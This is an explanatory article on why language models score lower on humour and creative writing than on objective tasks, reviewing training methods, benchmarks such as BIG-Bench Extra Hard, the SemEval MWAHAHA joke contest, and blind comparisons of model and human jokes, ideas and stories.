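# Why language models score lower on creativity and humour than on objective questions

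## What it means to score lower on a subjective task

As of 2026, large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer hard questions in mathematics, science and programming with high accuracy. People who read their jokes, stories and poems are often less impressed, and researchers have tried to measure and explain the difference. Objective and creative tasks are tested in very different ways, so the size of the difference depends a good deal on what "lower" means.

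Two results from 2026 show the contrast. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B, an April 2026 model small enough to run on a workstation, scores 89.2% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, scored 20.8%. The newer model's sample code includes a prompt for a short joke about saving computer memory, but none of the seventeen rows in its results table covers jokes. In October, *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) described an attempt to train a model to be funny in conversation. Two models worked through everyday chores together, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet, and automatic rewards replaced live human judges. The part of the humour score that came from an audience improved by 0.0092, short of the registered target of 0.015.

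### How a model learns

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, the model predicts each next word in an enormous quantity of existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model. It can continue a sonnet or a police report, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question, because a question in existing text may well be followed by more questions.

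Preference training supplies that tendency. People look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Asking people about every answer the model produces in training would cost far too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to reproduce the human choices. It gives each answer a score $s$, and the usual assumption is that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

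$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. This stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Developers can do without the reward model when a fixed rule can mark the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes several attempts at one problem and a program marks each. *SUPERNOVA* (Suvarna, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version, in which the program extracts the final answer, tidies its formatting and compares it with a stored answer. A match gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. The group's average reward is then subtracted from each attempt's reward. If two attempts out of eight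 succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes count as +0.75 and the failures as −0.25, and the model shifts towards the kind of working that led to the successes. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt comes out at zero and the model learns nothing, so Suvarna and colleagues discarded such questions.

A joke has no stored answer to check it against. A developer who wants to reward or grade jokes without paying people can give a general language model written instructions for marking them. A model used this way is called an AI judge and, unlike a reward model, needs no special training on human choices.

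One system may use several of these signals. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, gave an existing model more next-word training on discussions of *New Yorker* cartoon captions. They then trained it on worked examples of how a caption writer reasons, and finally rewarded it for choosing the right caption. An AI judge added marks for style and for reasoning that identified the important details in the drawing, but only when the model chose correctly.

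### Objective questions and subjective tasks

An objective question, such as a maths problem or a coding task with a set of tests, has an answer that a fixed procedure can mark right or wrong. A subjective task, such as writing a joke, story or poem, can only be judged by people, who may disagree about how good the result is. Many tasks fall between the two because a program could check some of their requirements but not others.

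Judging a pun is partly subjective. *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), a survey of research on computational humour, distinguishes homographic puns, where one spelling carries two meanings, from heterographic puns, where two differently spelled words sound alike. "The banker quit because he had lost interest" is homographic. A reader can use a dictionary to confirm that both meanings of "interest" fit, but not to settle whether the pun is funny.

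*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests 17 models on eight creativity tasks, several of which combine objective and subjective criteria. One asks for a story of at most five sentences that uses the words "petrol", "diesel" and "pump" in unconventional ways. A program can count the sentences and look for the words, but a reader has to judge whether the uses are unconventional. Another asks for code that solves a problem without certain ordinary tools, such as the "while" loop. A maths task gives the model a problem with known solutions and asks for a different one. Assessing the answer is similar to judging a proof for its elegance, because the solution must be correct, which is a matter of fact, and also new in some interesting way, which is a matter of judgement.

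People can agree fairly well about some literary qualities and rather poorly about some mathematical ones, so a mathematical task isn't always more objective than a literary one. Hou and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.45 for whether a maths solution was novel and 0.66 for whether a story's theme and content were original. The samples were small and the two figures come from different exercises, so the exact difference means little.

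Test designers can also make humour tasks more objective. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) has models explain *New Yorker* captions in fewer than 200 words. An AI judge passes or fails each explanation by comparing it with a short prepared note of the crucial comic point. A test of this sort can catch a plain mistake, much as an arithmetic test can. When a cartoon's joke depended on a Superman catchphrase, one partly trained model built by Vural and colleagues explained it as wordplay on "plane" and left Superman out.

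"Objective" describes how a question is marked, and objective questions can still be hard for models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) sets 85 picture puzzles with exact answers, such as counting the loops in a tangle. In July 2026 the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of them, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%.

### Three senses of "lower"

The claim that models score lower on subjective tasks can mean that their scores are further below the top of the scale than on objective ones. It can also mean that their work falls further short of good human work, so that readers usually prefer a skilled writer's story to a model's. Or it can mean that models are improving more slowly at jokes than at maths, whatever their present scores.

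A low score on a test can go with very fast improvement. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of questions meant to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. Gemma 4 31B scores only 19.5% on it without tools, yet leading models gained 30 percentage points on it in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field.

Whether a model scores above or below human level depends heavily on which people it is compared with. When Vural and colleagues asked which of five captions belonged to a cartoon, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right 83% of the time. Non-experts were right 53% of the time, and a professional caption writer got every one right.

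Scores on objective and subjective tasks are also hard to compare because they use different scales. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of maths problems, and readers rate its jokes at an average of 3 on a funniness scale from 1 to 5. The 3 could be converted to 60%, because it is three fifths of the maximum, or just as defensibly to 50%, because it is halfway between 1 and 5. The gap would be 30 points in the first case and 40 in the second. A more serious problem is that the steps on the funniness scale may not be equal, whereas each extra percentage point in maths stands for the same number of solved problems. Nobody knows whether going from 2 to 3 in funniness takes the same improvement as going from 4 to 5. Professional comedians might average only 3.5 with the same raters, in which case the model's 3 would be close to the best available work.

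Rankings have this problem too. In a pairwise comparison a judge sees two items and picks the better one, and a formula turns many such picks into a rating for each competitor. The best-known formula is Elo, which comes from chess. Stanford HAI lists ratings from a public site called Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models. In March 2026 Anthropic stood at 1,503, OpenAI at 1,481 and DeepSeek at 1,424. Under the Elo formula, a lead of $d$ points gives an expected share of wins of

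$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of the time, and a lead of 79 points about 61%. Adding a thousand points to every rating would change none of these predictions. The scale has no top, and a table of models contains no human writer, so the ratings carry no information about the distance to either. The 30 points gained on an exam and the 22 points between two companies have nothing in common except the word "points".

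Researchers can compare a model with people on the same task, or compare results on the same task at two dates. They can also score a humour task and a logic task in the same units, roughly as one well-known benchmark does.

### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BIG-Bench Extra Hard, released in 2025, consists of 23 reasoning tasks. Each is a harder replacement for a task in an earlier collection, BIG-Bench Hard, made after the best models had come close to full marks on many of the old tasks. Most are about things like logic, counting and arithmetic, but one is about humour. It uses entries to the *New Yorker* caption contest, which very large numbers of people have rated. The model must pick out the one caption that the public ranked in the top ten from others ranked between 1000th and 1009th.

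The humour task has an answer key, so a wrong choice lowers the score as much as a wrong sum would. Because the key records a crowd's taste, the task measures how well a model predicts what readers will like. A model could do well at it without being able to write a caption at all.

The first scores date from early 2025 and are now out of date. The best general-purpose model averaged 9.8%, and the best reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, averaged 44.8%. Both figures are harmonic means, which weak tasks pull down sharply. A model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. The reasoning models gained most on counting, planning, arithmetic and algorithms, and much less on tasks involving common sense, humour, sarcasm or causation.

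Overall scores have risen a great deal since. Google DeepMind reports 74.4% for Gemma 4 31B, against 19.3% for Gemma 3 27B. The older model ran without step-by-step working, so the gain reflects both a better model and more thinking time. The figures also appear to be ordinary averages over questions, so they can't be compared directly with the 44.8%. And a single score for 23 tasks doesn't show how well a model did on the caption task. If the tasks count equally, that task makes up about 4% of the total, and a model could score above 95% overall while guessing at every caption.

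Skill at maths also doesn't help a model equally on every task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Suvarna and colleagues point to two models, OpenReasoner-7B and OpenThinker-7B, that improved on their base models by more than 50% on a hard maths exam but lost up to 8% on tasks from the benchmark.

Vural and colleagues also tested models on a simpler version of the caption task. They showed the models only two captions at a time, one from the crowd's top ten and one ranked 1000th to 1009th, so guessing would give 50%. They ran three other caption tests as well. The scores below are percentages correct, and the last column shows the largest model they trained specially for the purpose.

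| Task | Guessing | One expert | Non-experts | o3 | Specially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the caption that belongs to the cartoon, out of five | 20 | 100 | 53.0 | 83.3 | 69.3 |
| Pick the crowd's favourite of two captions | 50 | 100 | 65.6 | 62.9 | 76.1 |
| Top ten against rank 1000–1009 | 50 | 60 | 54.7 | 69.1 | 62.6 |
| Rank 30–39 against rank 300–309 | 50 | 40 | 52.3 | 54.6 | 50.9 |

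Matching a cartoon to its caption is close to an objective question, since only one of the five captions belongs to it. On that task, o3 covered 79% of the distance between guessing and full marks. On the top-ten task, which depends on taste, it covered 38%. Even with that lower score, o3 did better than the people tested, agreeing with the crowd more often than the non-experts or the expert did.

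The expert's 60% should be interpreted cautiously because it comes from one person. Vural and colleagues suggest that professionals value originality and craft, while a crowd rewards what is easy to get. Whether or not that explains the expert's score, someone with excellent judgement can lose marks on this test by disagreeing with the majority. The score ceiling is the highest accuracy any judge could reach, given how much the human raters disagree. It is practically 100% on a maths exam but may be a good deal lower on a caption test, so a model at 69% may be nearer to the ceiling than it appears.

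Evidence on whether extra reasoning helps with humour is mixed. When Vural and colleagues asked a mid-sized open model to work step by step, its score for finding the right caption rose from 46.7% to 49.3%, while its score on the top-ten task fell from 52.0% to 49.7%. Those results fit the early pattern from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, but the model's improvement from 49.9% to 57.7% at picking the crowd's favourite of two captions does not. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a survey of models that handle both pictures and text, also found no consistent benefit from reasoning. One model gained 17 points at detecting dark humour when it reasoned at length, but only about 2 points on another humour test. On a caption-selection task where people reach 94%, the survey puts the best model, GPT-4o, at 82.3%. People therefore do lead on some versions of the caption problem, although GPT-4o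 was already old when the survey appeared.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the gap, and more than one may be true. The first is that jokes and stories have no answer key, so developers can't reliably reward good ones with the kind of training that made models strong at maths. The second is that preference training pushes a model towards the few sorts of answer that most raters like, which makes its jokes and stories alike. The third is that good comic and literary writing depends on life experience, something to say and an audience to watch, and a model has none of these. The fourth is that much of the gap comes from faulty scoring, because raters disagree, AI judges favour certain styles, and readers may mark a piece down once they know a machine wrote it.

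These explanations make different predictions. If models score lower because these tasks have no answer key, a good enough automatic judge of jokes should make models funnier. If preference training is the cause, base models should produce more varied work than the finished models developers make from them. If models lack experience and an audience, neither a better judge nor removing preference training should help much. If the scoring is at fault, the gap should shrink when raters do not know who wrote what, and when human writers take the same test.

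## How well models write jokes

Explaining, ranking and writing jokes are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the others. Vural and colleagues' caption tests mainly measure ranking. In another ranking study, published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)*, Miller, Amir and colleagues (2026) had five models play the party game Cards Against Humanity. The models agreed with each other on which card was funniest more often than they agreed with human players.

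Models were weak at explaining jokes a few years ago. In a 2023 study of *New Yorker* captions by Hessel and colleagues, people preferred human explanations to GPT-4's more than two thirds of the time. Newer models do well at the related task of matching a caption to its cartoon, and o3 easily beat the non-experts at it. Models are less reliable when a joke depends on local knowledge. One of the 2026 workshop papers, a small pilot study of Arabic humour, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had all been out for some months. It found recurring trouble with sarcasm, dialect words, cultural references and jokes that depend on a switch between formal and everyday Arabic.

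### The same 25 jokes

In one of the first systematic tests of joke writing, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) repeatedly prompted ChatGPT for jokes and collected 1,008 of them. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) reports that more than 90% of these were the same 25 jokes.

The count measures variety, not funniness. Someone who asked ChatGPT for one joke would have got a serviceable old one and noticed the repetition only after asking several more times. The test was also run on a model from early 2023. Tikhonov and Ivanov still rely on the result, as do Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues (2026) in *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, but neither paper cites a repeat of the test on a newer model. The 90% figure is therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026, which may repeat themselves much less or only a little less.

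### The MWAHAHA contest

If a request for a joke leaves the subject open, a model can answer with one it has memorised. SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests, tried to prevent this in its first joke-writing contest, MWAHAHA (Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate), which ran in early 2026. Under the rules in SemEval's announcement, *MWAHAHA* (2025), each joke had to either contain two given words that rarely appear together or relate to a given news headline, so existing jokes were unlikely to fit. A separate, English-only part of the contest asked for captions of at most 20 words for short animated images.

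Nearly all the text jokes were about headlines, so the contest mostly tested topical jokes, like those in a late-night host's opening monologue. Šuppa and colleagues report that of the 300 test items in each language, 275 had only a headline, 24 had a headline and a pair of words, and one had only a pair of words. Entries had to refer to the headline without copying it, use any required words exactly as given, and stay under 900 characters in English and Spanish or 300 in Chinese.

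*SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 teams submitted systems. Voters then chose the funnier of two jokes that different systems had written for the same item. Anyone on the internet could vote, and the organisers also paid raters recruited through Prolific (MWAHAHA, *Results*). The teams could not vote in the final round (Chiruzzo, 2026, *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*).

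The organisers also entered a baseline, a simple system that the others should be able to beat. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models from 2025, with simple prompts, and it tied for first place in every part of the contest. The table gives the final ratings that Šuppa and colleagues report for the text jokes. The share of votes comes from the Elo formula, and systems tie for first when the votes show no statistically significant difference between them.

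| Language | Systems | Baseline's rating | Best other system | Expected share of votes against the baseline | Tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33 | 1081 | 1080 | 50% | 9 |
| Spanish | 16 | 1140 | 1182 | 56% | 2 |
| Chinese | 21 | 1053 | 1120 | 60% | 8 |

In English, no other system was rated higher than the baseline. The top systems in Spanish and Chinese were rated somewhat higher than the baseline, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

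The tied systems may not have been equally funny. Tikhonov and Ivanov's entry, one of the nine in the English tie, had a rating of 1041 with a 95% confidence interval from 1009 to 1064, so a real difference of 20 or 30 points could easily have gone unnoticed, though a very large one would have shown up.

Some systems were clearly worse than others. In December 2025 the organisers posted *Results of the Eval Trial phase*, with ratings from a practice round. The English ratings ranged from 869 to 1282, so the top system should win about 92% of its votes against the bottom one. The top system was 186 points ahead of the baseline, which corresponds to winning about 74% of votes against it. In the final, what appears to be the same team finished one point behind the baseline. The practice round's scoring may partly explain the difference, because the organisers counted only each participant's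 highest-rated submission, which gave teams with several submissions more chances of a lucky set of votes.

The entry by Šuppa and colleagues shows how much extra work could go into a tie. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four stages:

- A planning stage looked up four relevant examples in a collection of 98 jokes, chose a premise and picked two ideas to bring into collision.
- A writing stage produced twelve jokes from the plan.
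- A critical stage listed faults, such as a predictable punchline, and revised one or two of the jokes.
- A judging stage scored the surviving jokes on things like surprise and the strength of the last clause, and kept the best.

The team reviewed the output by hand while building the system and saw clear progress between versions. Moving to twelve candidates helped, and adding the joke collection helped most. In the public vote, the system's English jokes rated 36 points below the baseline, within the same tied group. Its Spanish jokes had the highest rating, 42 points above the baseline, although the prompts were in English and the joke collection was mostly English. Šuppa and colleagues had no firm explanation for the difference between languages and treated the Spanish lead as only suggestive. They also let models call the four stages as tools in any order, but saw no consistent improvement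 on a sample of twelve items.

Bazzo, Faé and colleagues (2026) argue in *INF-rsrs at SemEval-2026 Task 1* that models reach a "hard ceiling" in creative work that simple prompting can't get past. Their system, which was also in the English tie, drew candidates from several families of models and then selected among them, but it didn't clearly get past the ceiling either. The results therefore fit the idea that clever arrangements of existing models add little, but are weaker evidence that the ceiling limits only simple prompting.

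MWAHAHA included no human-written jokes, so its ratings, like Arena's, don't show how close the best systems came to good human writers. A joke can also win without being funny, because a voter who finds both jokes weak can still pick the better one. IberLEF's *HAHA* (2026), a later contest in Spanish, used the same design for its joke-writing task and also compared only machine-written jokes.

Two other projects, *HumorRank* (2026) and *HumorGen* (2026), used AI judges to rank models on MWAHAHA's headlines. Their rankings separate the models more sharply than the public vote separated the contest entries, but a study by Agrawal and Mamidi in the workshop volume gives a reason to be cautious about them. They had five versions of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, write jokes on 50 themes. The versions ranged from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).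 An AI judge ranked the five exactly in order of size, whereas human raters found no significant difference overall. On the themes where the raters agreed, they preferred the largest model, so size may help a little.

### Against average people

Comparing models with people requires raters who don't know who wrote each joke. Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) ran an early comparison of this kind in *How funny is ChatGPT?*. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 and members of the public the same humour prompts, then asked other people to rate how funny the results were. The ChatGPT jokes were rated at least as funny as the human ones. Nearly 70% of participants found ChatGPT funnier and around 25% preferred the human jokes, according to Axios' *AI asks* (2025).

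Gorenz and Schwarz tested roughly the same generation of ChatGPT that had kept repeating 25 jokes, but the two results are compatible. They set specific tasks, which a stock joke wouldn't have answered, and their raters judged jokes one at a time, so repetition across a thousand requests would not have affected the scores.

Ordinary people asked to be funny on demand are also fairly easy for a model to beat. Most people are funny in conversation with friends whose history they share, and a researcher's written prompt removes both the conversation and the shared history. The comparison is fair in that both sides had the same task, but it is weak evidence of how funny the same people are with their friends.

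Axios also describes research in which GPT-4o did better than people at text-based humour but not at image-based humour.

### Against popular amateurs

In *AI Humor Generation*, Kim and Chilton (2025) tested AI image captions against much stronger human competition. They took images from popular Instagram humour accounts and collected the five most upvoted human comments on each. They then added five captions by GPT-4o and five by HumorSkills, their own system. They recruited raters from Generation Z who said they liked this kind of humour. The raters saw the 15 captions for each image in random order and did not know that AI had written any of them.

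HumorSkills first has GPT-4o describe the picture in detail and look for anything odd in it. GPT-4o then connects the scene to common experiences of young people, such as student loans or a group project going wrong. A version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on 80 popular Instagram comments writes 30 captions, half drawing on those experiences and half sticking to the picture. A final model ranks the captions by Generation Z's tastes and keeps the best five.

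On a scale where 1 meant "not funny", 3 "somewhat funny" and 5 "very funny", the Instagram comments averaged 2.35, HumorSkills 2.27 and plain GPT-4o 2.06. The highest-rated caption in the study was HumorSkills' "minecraft character looking ahh", for a photo of a bearded man whose head someone had cropped into a block shape. It scored 3.62. The best human caption, "American instruments", scored 3.39 and was for a photo of a guitar and a machine gun hanging side by side on a wall. GPT-4o's best, "Running on fumes, literally", scored 2.81 and was for a photo of a runner with a cigarette.

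Kim and Chilton conclude that HumorSkills was as funny as the top comments, because the human lead of 0.08 was not statistically significant. This slightly overstates the evidence, since the result only just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.053) and the confidence interval for the human lead ran from about zero to 0.16. The data are compatible with anything from no difference to a human lead three quarters as large as the lead HumorSkills had over GPT-4o. The 6,015 ratings also came from only 32 people, most of whom gave neither age nor gender, so it isn't clear how well they represent the intended audience.

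The human captions also had an advantage that Tikhonov and Ivanov say is common in such studies, because an audience had already selected them, whereas researchers often take a model's jokes more or less as they come. The top five comments under a popular post may have been chosen from hundreds. HumorSkills also had a selection step, but it chose from 30 captions and had no real audience. Plain GPT-4o had no selection step, so when it scored 0.29 below the Instagram comments, its ordinary output was being compared with the best of a crowd's. The average Instagram comment might well have scored lower than GPT-4o's captions.

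None of the three averages reached "somewhat funny". A gap of 0.29 on a five-point scale is real but modest. GPT-4o dates from 2024. Kim and Chilton also tested captions for everyday photographs and museum art, and HumorSkills again beat GPT-4o, by 0.29 points on the photographs and 0.18 on the art. Those tests did not include human captions.

### Against professionals

Gorenz and Schwarz also compared ChatGPT 3.5 with professional comedy writers. They asked it for satirical headlines in the style of *The Onion* and had people rate these alongside headlines *The Onion* had published, again without knowing which were which. The raters found ChatGPT's headlines about as funny as the published ones. This is impressive for such an old model, but an *Onion* headline is a single sentence in a famous and consistent style, and is probably among the easiest kinds of professional comedy to imitate.

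Roast comedy, in which comedians insult a celebrity who is present, gave a similar result. In a paper from the volume that Miller and colleagues edited, Lemmens, Genette and colleagues compared material from Comedy Central's televised roasts with roasts written by GPT-4o. People rated snippets of both without knowing the source, and the ratings did not differ significantly. The same people then guessed which snippets were AI-written and did not do very well. However, GPT-4o kept reusing certain phrases to sound like a roast comedian. This may not bother a rater who sees a few snippets, but it would probably bother an audience hearing a full set.

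Professionals sometimes rate individual machine jokes very highly. In *JEST* (Toplyn and Amir, 2026), seven writers with over 120 combined years of television joke writing scored 80 short texts from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny), without knowing where the texts came from. The jokes came from Witscript, a program that uses a language model to follow joke-writing procedures designed by a human expert. One setup is that couples who laugh together tend to stay together, and the reply is "Unless the laughter is because one of them just fell off the roof." Three of the writers independently gave this joke a 3.

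These scores don't measure how funny machine-written comedy is on average, because Toplyn and Amir hand-picked the texts to cover the whole scale and included deliberately unfunny ones. The final scores also came from only three of the seven writers, who were more generous than the rest. The two strictest writers gave the same 80 texts averages of 0.51 and 0.35.

One working comedian reports much better results, though his evidence is anecdotal. In *Could AI replace me?*, an August column for the comedy website Chortle, Millerick (2026) explains that he paid a company to build a model from 15 years of his stand-up so that it could perform in his Edinburgh show. He calls it "terrifyingly good" and says that every comic, agent and producer he showed it to reacted first with awe and then with panic. He had a show to promote, and he mentions no blind comparison of the model's jokes with his own.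 The column includes a passage by the model, with a line about outsourcing its personality "to a server in Reykjavik". The line reads like a comedian's, but only someone who knew all of Millerick's old material could judge how much of it was new.

The blind comparisons with professionals cover only two short forms, headlines and insults, and in both an old model did about as well as the professionals. Amir, Ngo and colleagues, also in the 2026 workshop volume, tested a newer model. They had three professional comedians rate 200 jokes by GPT-5.4, 200 by GPT-4o and the 80 texts from JEST for originality and funniness. The study aimed to find automatic measures of originality, and the best combination of measures had a correlation of 0.40 with the comedians' ratings, where 1 would be perfect. All 480 texts were machine-written, so the study doesn't show whether the comedians would have rated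 their own jokes higher.

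## How well models write fiction and produce ideas

Models tend to beat the average person on short tests of imagination, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, but people's stories are usually more original. Psychologists designed the short tests for people, and AI researchers now use them because each takes only a few minutes and a program can often score the answers. Stories take longer to judge, and experts and ordinary readers can disagree about which ones are creative.

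### Naming unrelated words

One widely used test, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. It is a divergent thinking test, which means that it rewards many or unusual ideas instead of one right answer. A program scores it with word embeddings, lists of numbers that reflect which words tend to appear together in a very large amount of text. "Cup" and "saucer" appear in similar places, so their lists are similar. The score is the average distance between the words:

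$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \bigl(1 - \cos(w_i, w_j)\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words. The cosine is 1 for two words whose lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 for two unrelated words. Researchers usually count only the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs. If the cosine averages 0.2 across those pairs, the score is 80. Scores typically fall between 50 and 100.

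*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people who had taken the test online. The people came from five English-speaking countries, with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers in each of five age groups. Each model took the test 500 times, in a new conversation each time. The main comparison covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3, Gemini Pro and four open models (Pythia, StableLM, RedPajama and Vicuna). GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Gemini Pro roughly matched that average. A wider comparison added models released up to June 2025, all now old, and several of these also beat the average person. But the top half of people averaged higher than any model, and the top tenth scored higher still.

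A model can score below the average of the top half of people and still beat most people. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half falls at about the 79th percentile and the average of the top tenth at about the 96th. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word, its average rose to 85.6, which was higher than 72% of the human scores. Comparing models with the top scorers also sets the best human attempts against all of a model's attempts, including its bad ones.

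The "average person" also differs from study to study. People averaged 76.95 in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, a 2024 comparison with GPT-4, and 80.86 in a sample of 26,585 used in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026). If scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4's 85.6 would beat about 92% of the first group but only about 76% of the second. Small differences in scoring may explain part of the gap between the averages. Recruitment may explain more, since people who go to a creativity test's website to take it are probably better at it than most.

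*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* treats GPT-4's published lead on the classic tests as an upper bound. The tests are older than the models, so a model may have seen them, and good answers to them, in its training text.

### Ideas, puzzles and stories in one study

Most studies set only one kind of task, so comparing a model's ideas with its stories means comparing results from different people, raters and models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes*, avoided much of this problem by giving several kinds of task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and to groups of about 60 to 100 Chinese volunteers with an average age of about 20.

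For divergent thinking, the volunteers had two minutes to list creative uses for a brick and another two for a newspaper. Each model then had to list exactly as many uses as a particular volunteer had. The task for convergent thinking, which means finding the one answer that fits, was to find a word that connects three others, such as "cake" for "cream", "baking" and "wedding".

Three more tasks tested insight, the sudden change of view that solves a riddle. One task used riddles, such as one in which two people play five games of checkers without a draw and each wins an even number. The solution is that they were not playing each other. Another used puzzles about the parts of Chinese characters. The third used picture puzzles, such as the word "ground" placed above "London" for "London Underground".

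For creative writing, everyone wrote a story of four to six sentences using the words "wheat field", "send" and "footfall". They also wrote an advertising story of at least 600 words for an imaginary 3D television.

The table shows how far each model scored above (+) or below (−) people. Puzzle differences are in percentage points. Rating differences are in points on a seven-point scale and are the midpoints of the confidence intervals Zhang and colleagues report.

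| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a brick and a newspaper | Novelty | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Connecting word | Correct answers | +19 | +26 | +35 |
| Character puzzles | Correct answers | −9 | −9 | +21 |
| Misleading riddles | Correct answers | −20 | −6 | +6 |
| Picture puzzles | Correct answers | not tested | +32 (GPT-4-turbo) | +39 |
| Short story | Novelty | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
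| Advertising story | Novelty | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Advertising story | Effectiveness | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models outperform people in divergent thinking, convergent thinking and insight, but do worse in creative writing. On insight, this is fully true only of GPT-4o, because the two older models scored lower than people on both the character puzzles and the riddles. The picture puzzles also had English answers, which presumably made them harder for the Chinese volunteers.

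GPT-4o scored 30 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the character puzzles, but its short stories were no closer to the human ones in novelty. The intervals around the story results are wide, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed, but the stories showed no gain close to the one on the puzzles.

The models led on the novelty of uses for a brick, which is as much a matter of opinion as the novelty of a story, so the difference between objective and subjective tasks doesn't fully explain the results. The length of the work may matter more. Each use for a brick is a separate idea a few words long, whereas the raters judged a story's plot and characters as a whole.

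Novelty is only one measure of a good idea. The raters found the models' advertisements less original than people's but more persuasive, and a company selling televisions might well prefer them. For the brick and the newspaper, the two older models' ideas were more novel than people's but less practical.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that the models get their results by thinking creatively. In a further experiment, volunteers and models listed whatever words a prompt brought to mind, and the volunteers' words were further in meaning from the prompt. In another, people and models were again given picture puzzles, this time with several options that included the solution, and were told to choose the option that explained the picture most creatively. People now beat GPT-4o by 31 percentage points. The instruction may have caused some of this reversal, because only one option counted as correct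 and "most creative" is an odd way to ask for it.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study challenges belief that AI can't handle creative tasks* describes 2024 research with a similar pattern. Across 13 tasks, five trained judges placed the models on average at the 46th percentile of the human participants. The models did somewhat better in divergent thinking and problem solving than in creative writing. They may have ranked slightly below average overall because the researchers took care to get people's full effort, whereas volunteers with nothing to gain may not try very hard. Such differences in method probably help to explain why the earlier experiments listed in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) had conflicting results.

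### Stories against ordinary writers

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also compared haikus and film synopses written by models with human ones from two websites. On average, the words in the human texts were further apart in meaning than the words in GPT-4's texts. A program measured this distance, which is a poor guide to whether a poem is good. The researchers suggest that the human haikus may have scored higher because their writers kept less strictly to the traditional subject of nature.

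In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas used automatic measures and human judges to evaluate stories by 60 people and 60 models. The people were fluent English speakers in the UK who were not professional writers. Each writer received four sets of three words, such as "stamp, letter, send" or "organ, empire, comply", and was asked to write a story of at most five sentences for each set and avoid the obvious plot. After stories that were much too short or too long were removed, 431 remained. Each model wrote only one story per set, so one unusually good or bad model could not decide the result.

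On the automatic measures, the human stories were more novel, surprising and varied, while the models used more complex language. The models also repeated one another. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in their stories, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared twice.

Three groups of judges then rated the stories without being told who had written them:

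- Two graduate psychology students with creative writing experience served as experts. Their ratings generally agreed with the automatic measures.
- Ninety-six members of the public, five to a story, found the models' stories more creative than the human ones.
- Claude, Gemini and GPT-4, acting as AI judges, also preferred the models' stories.

Ismayilzada and colleagues traced the disagreement to what each group rewarded. The public and the AI judges gave higher marks to linguistically complex stories, such as those with more words, while the experts paid more attention to complexity of meaning. The experts were also much better at telling which stories a model had written. The expert panel was small, with two graduate students, neither of them an established author. But the split means that the same 60 models can rank ahead of ordinary people or behind them, depending on who judges the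 stories.

Both of those studies used models that are now old. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* (2026), published in the *Journal of Intelligence* in February, covers GPT-5, the latest commercial model when the researchers collected their texts. They gave Chinese eighth-grade students and GPT-5 three general essay topics, including "If I could do it again". They also gave 25 second-year university students and GPT-5 a harder task, which was to write speculative fiction about jobs in 2040, set in a world the researchers had partly sketched out. GPT-5 wrote 79 pieces for this task. Five trained raters scored every text separately for originality and effectiveness, which covered how well the writer had carried out the task.

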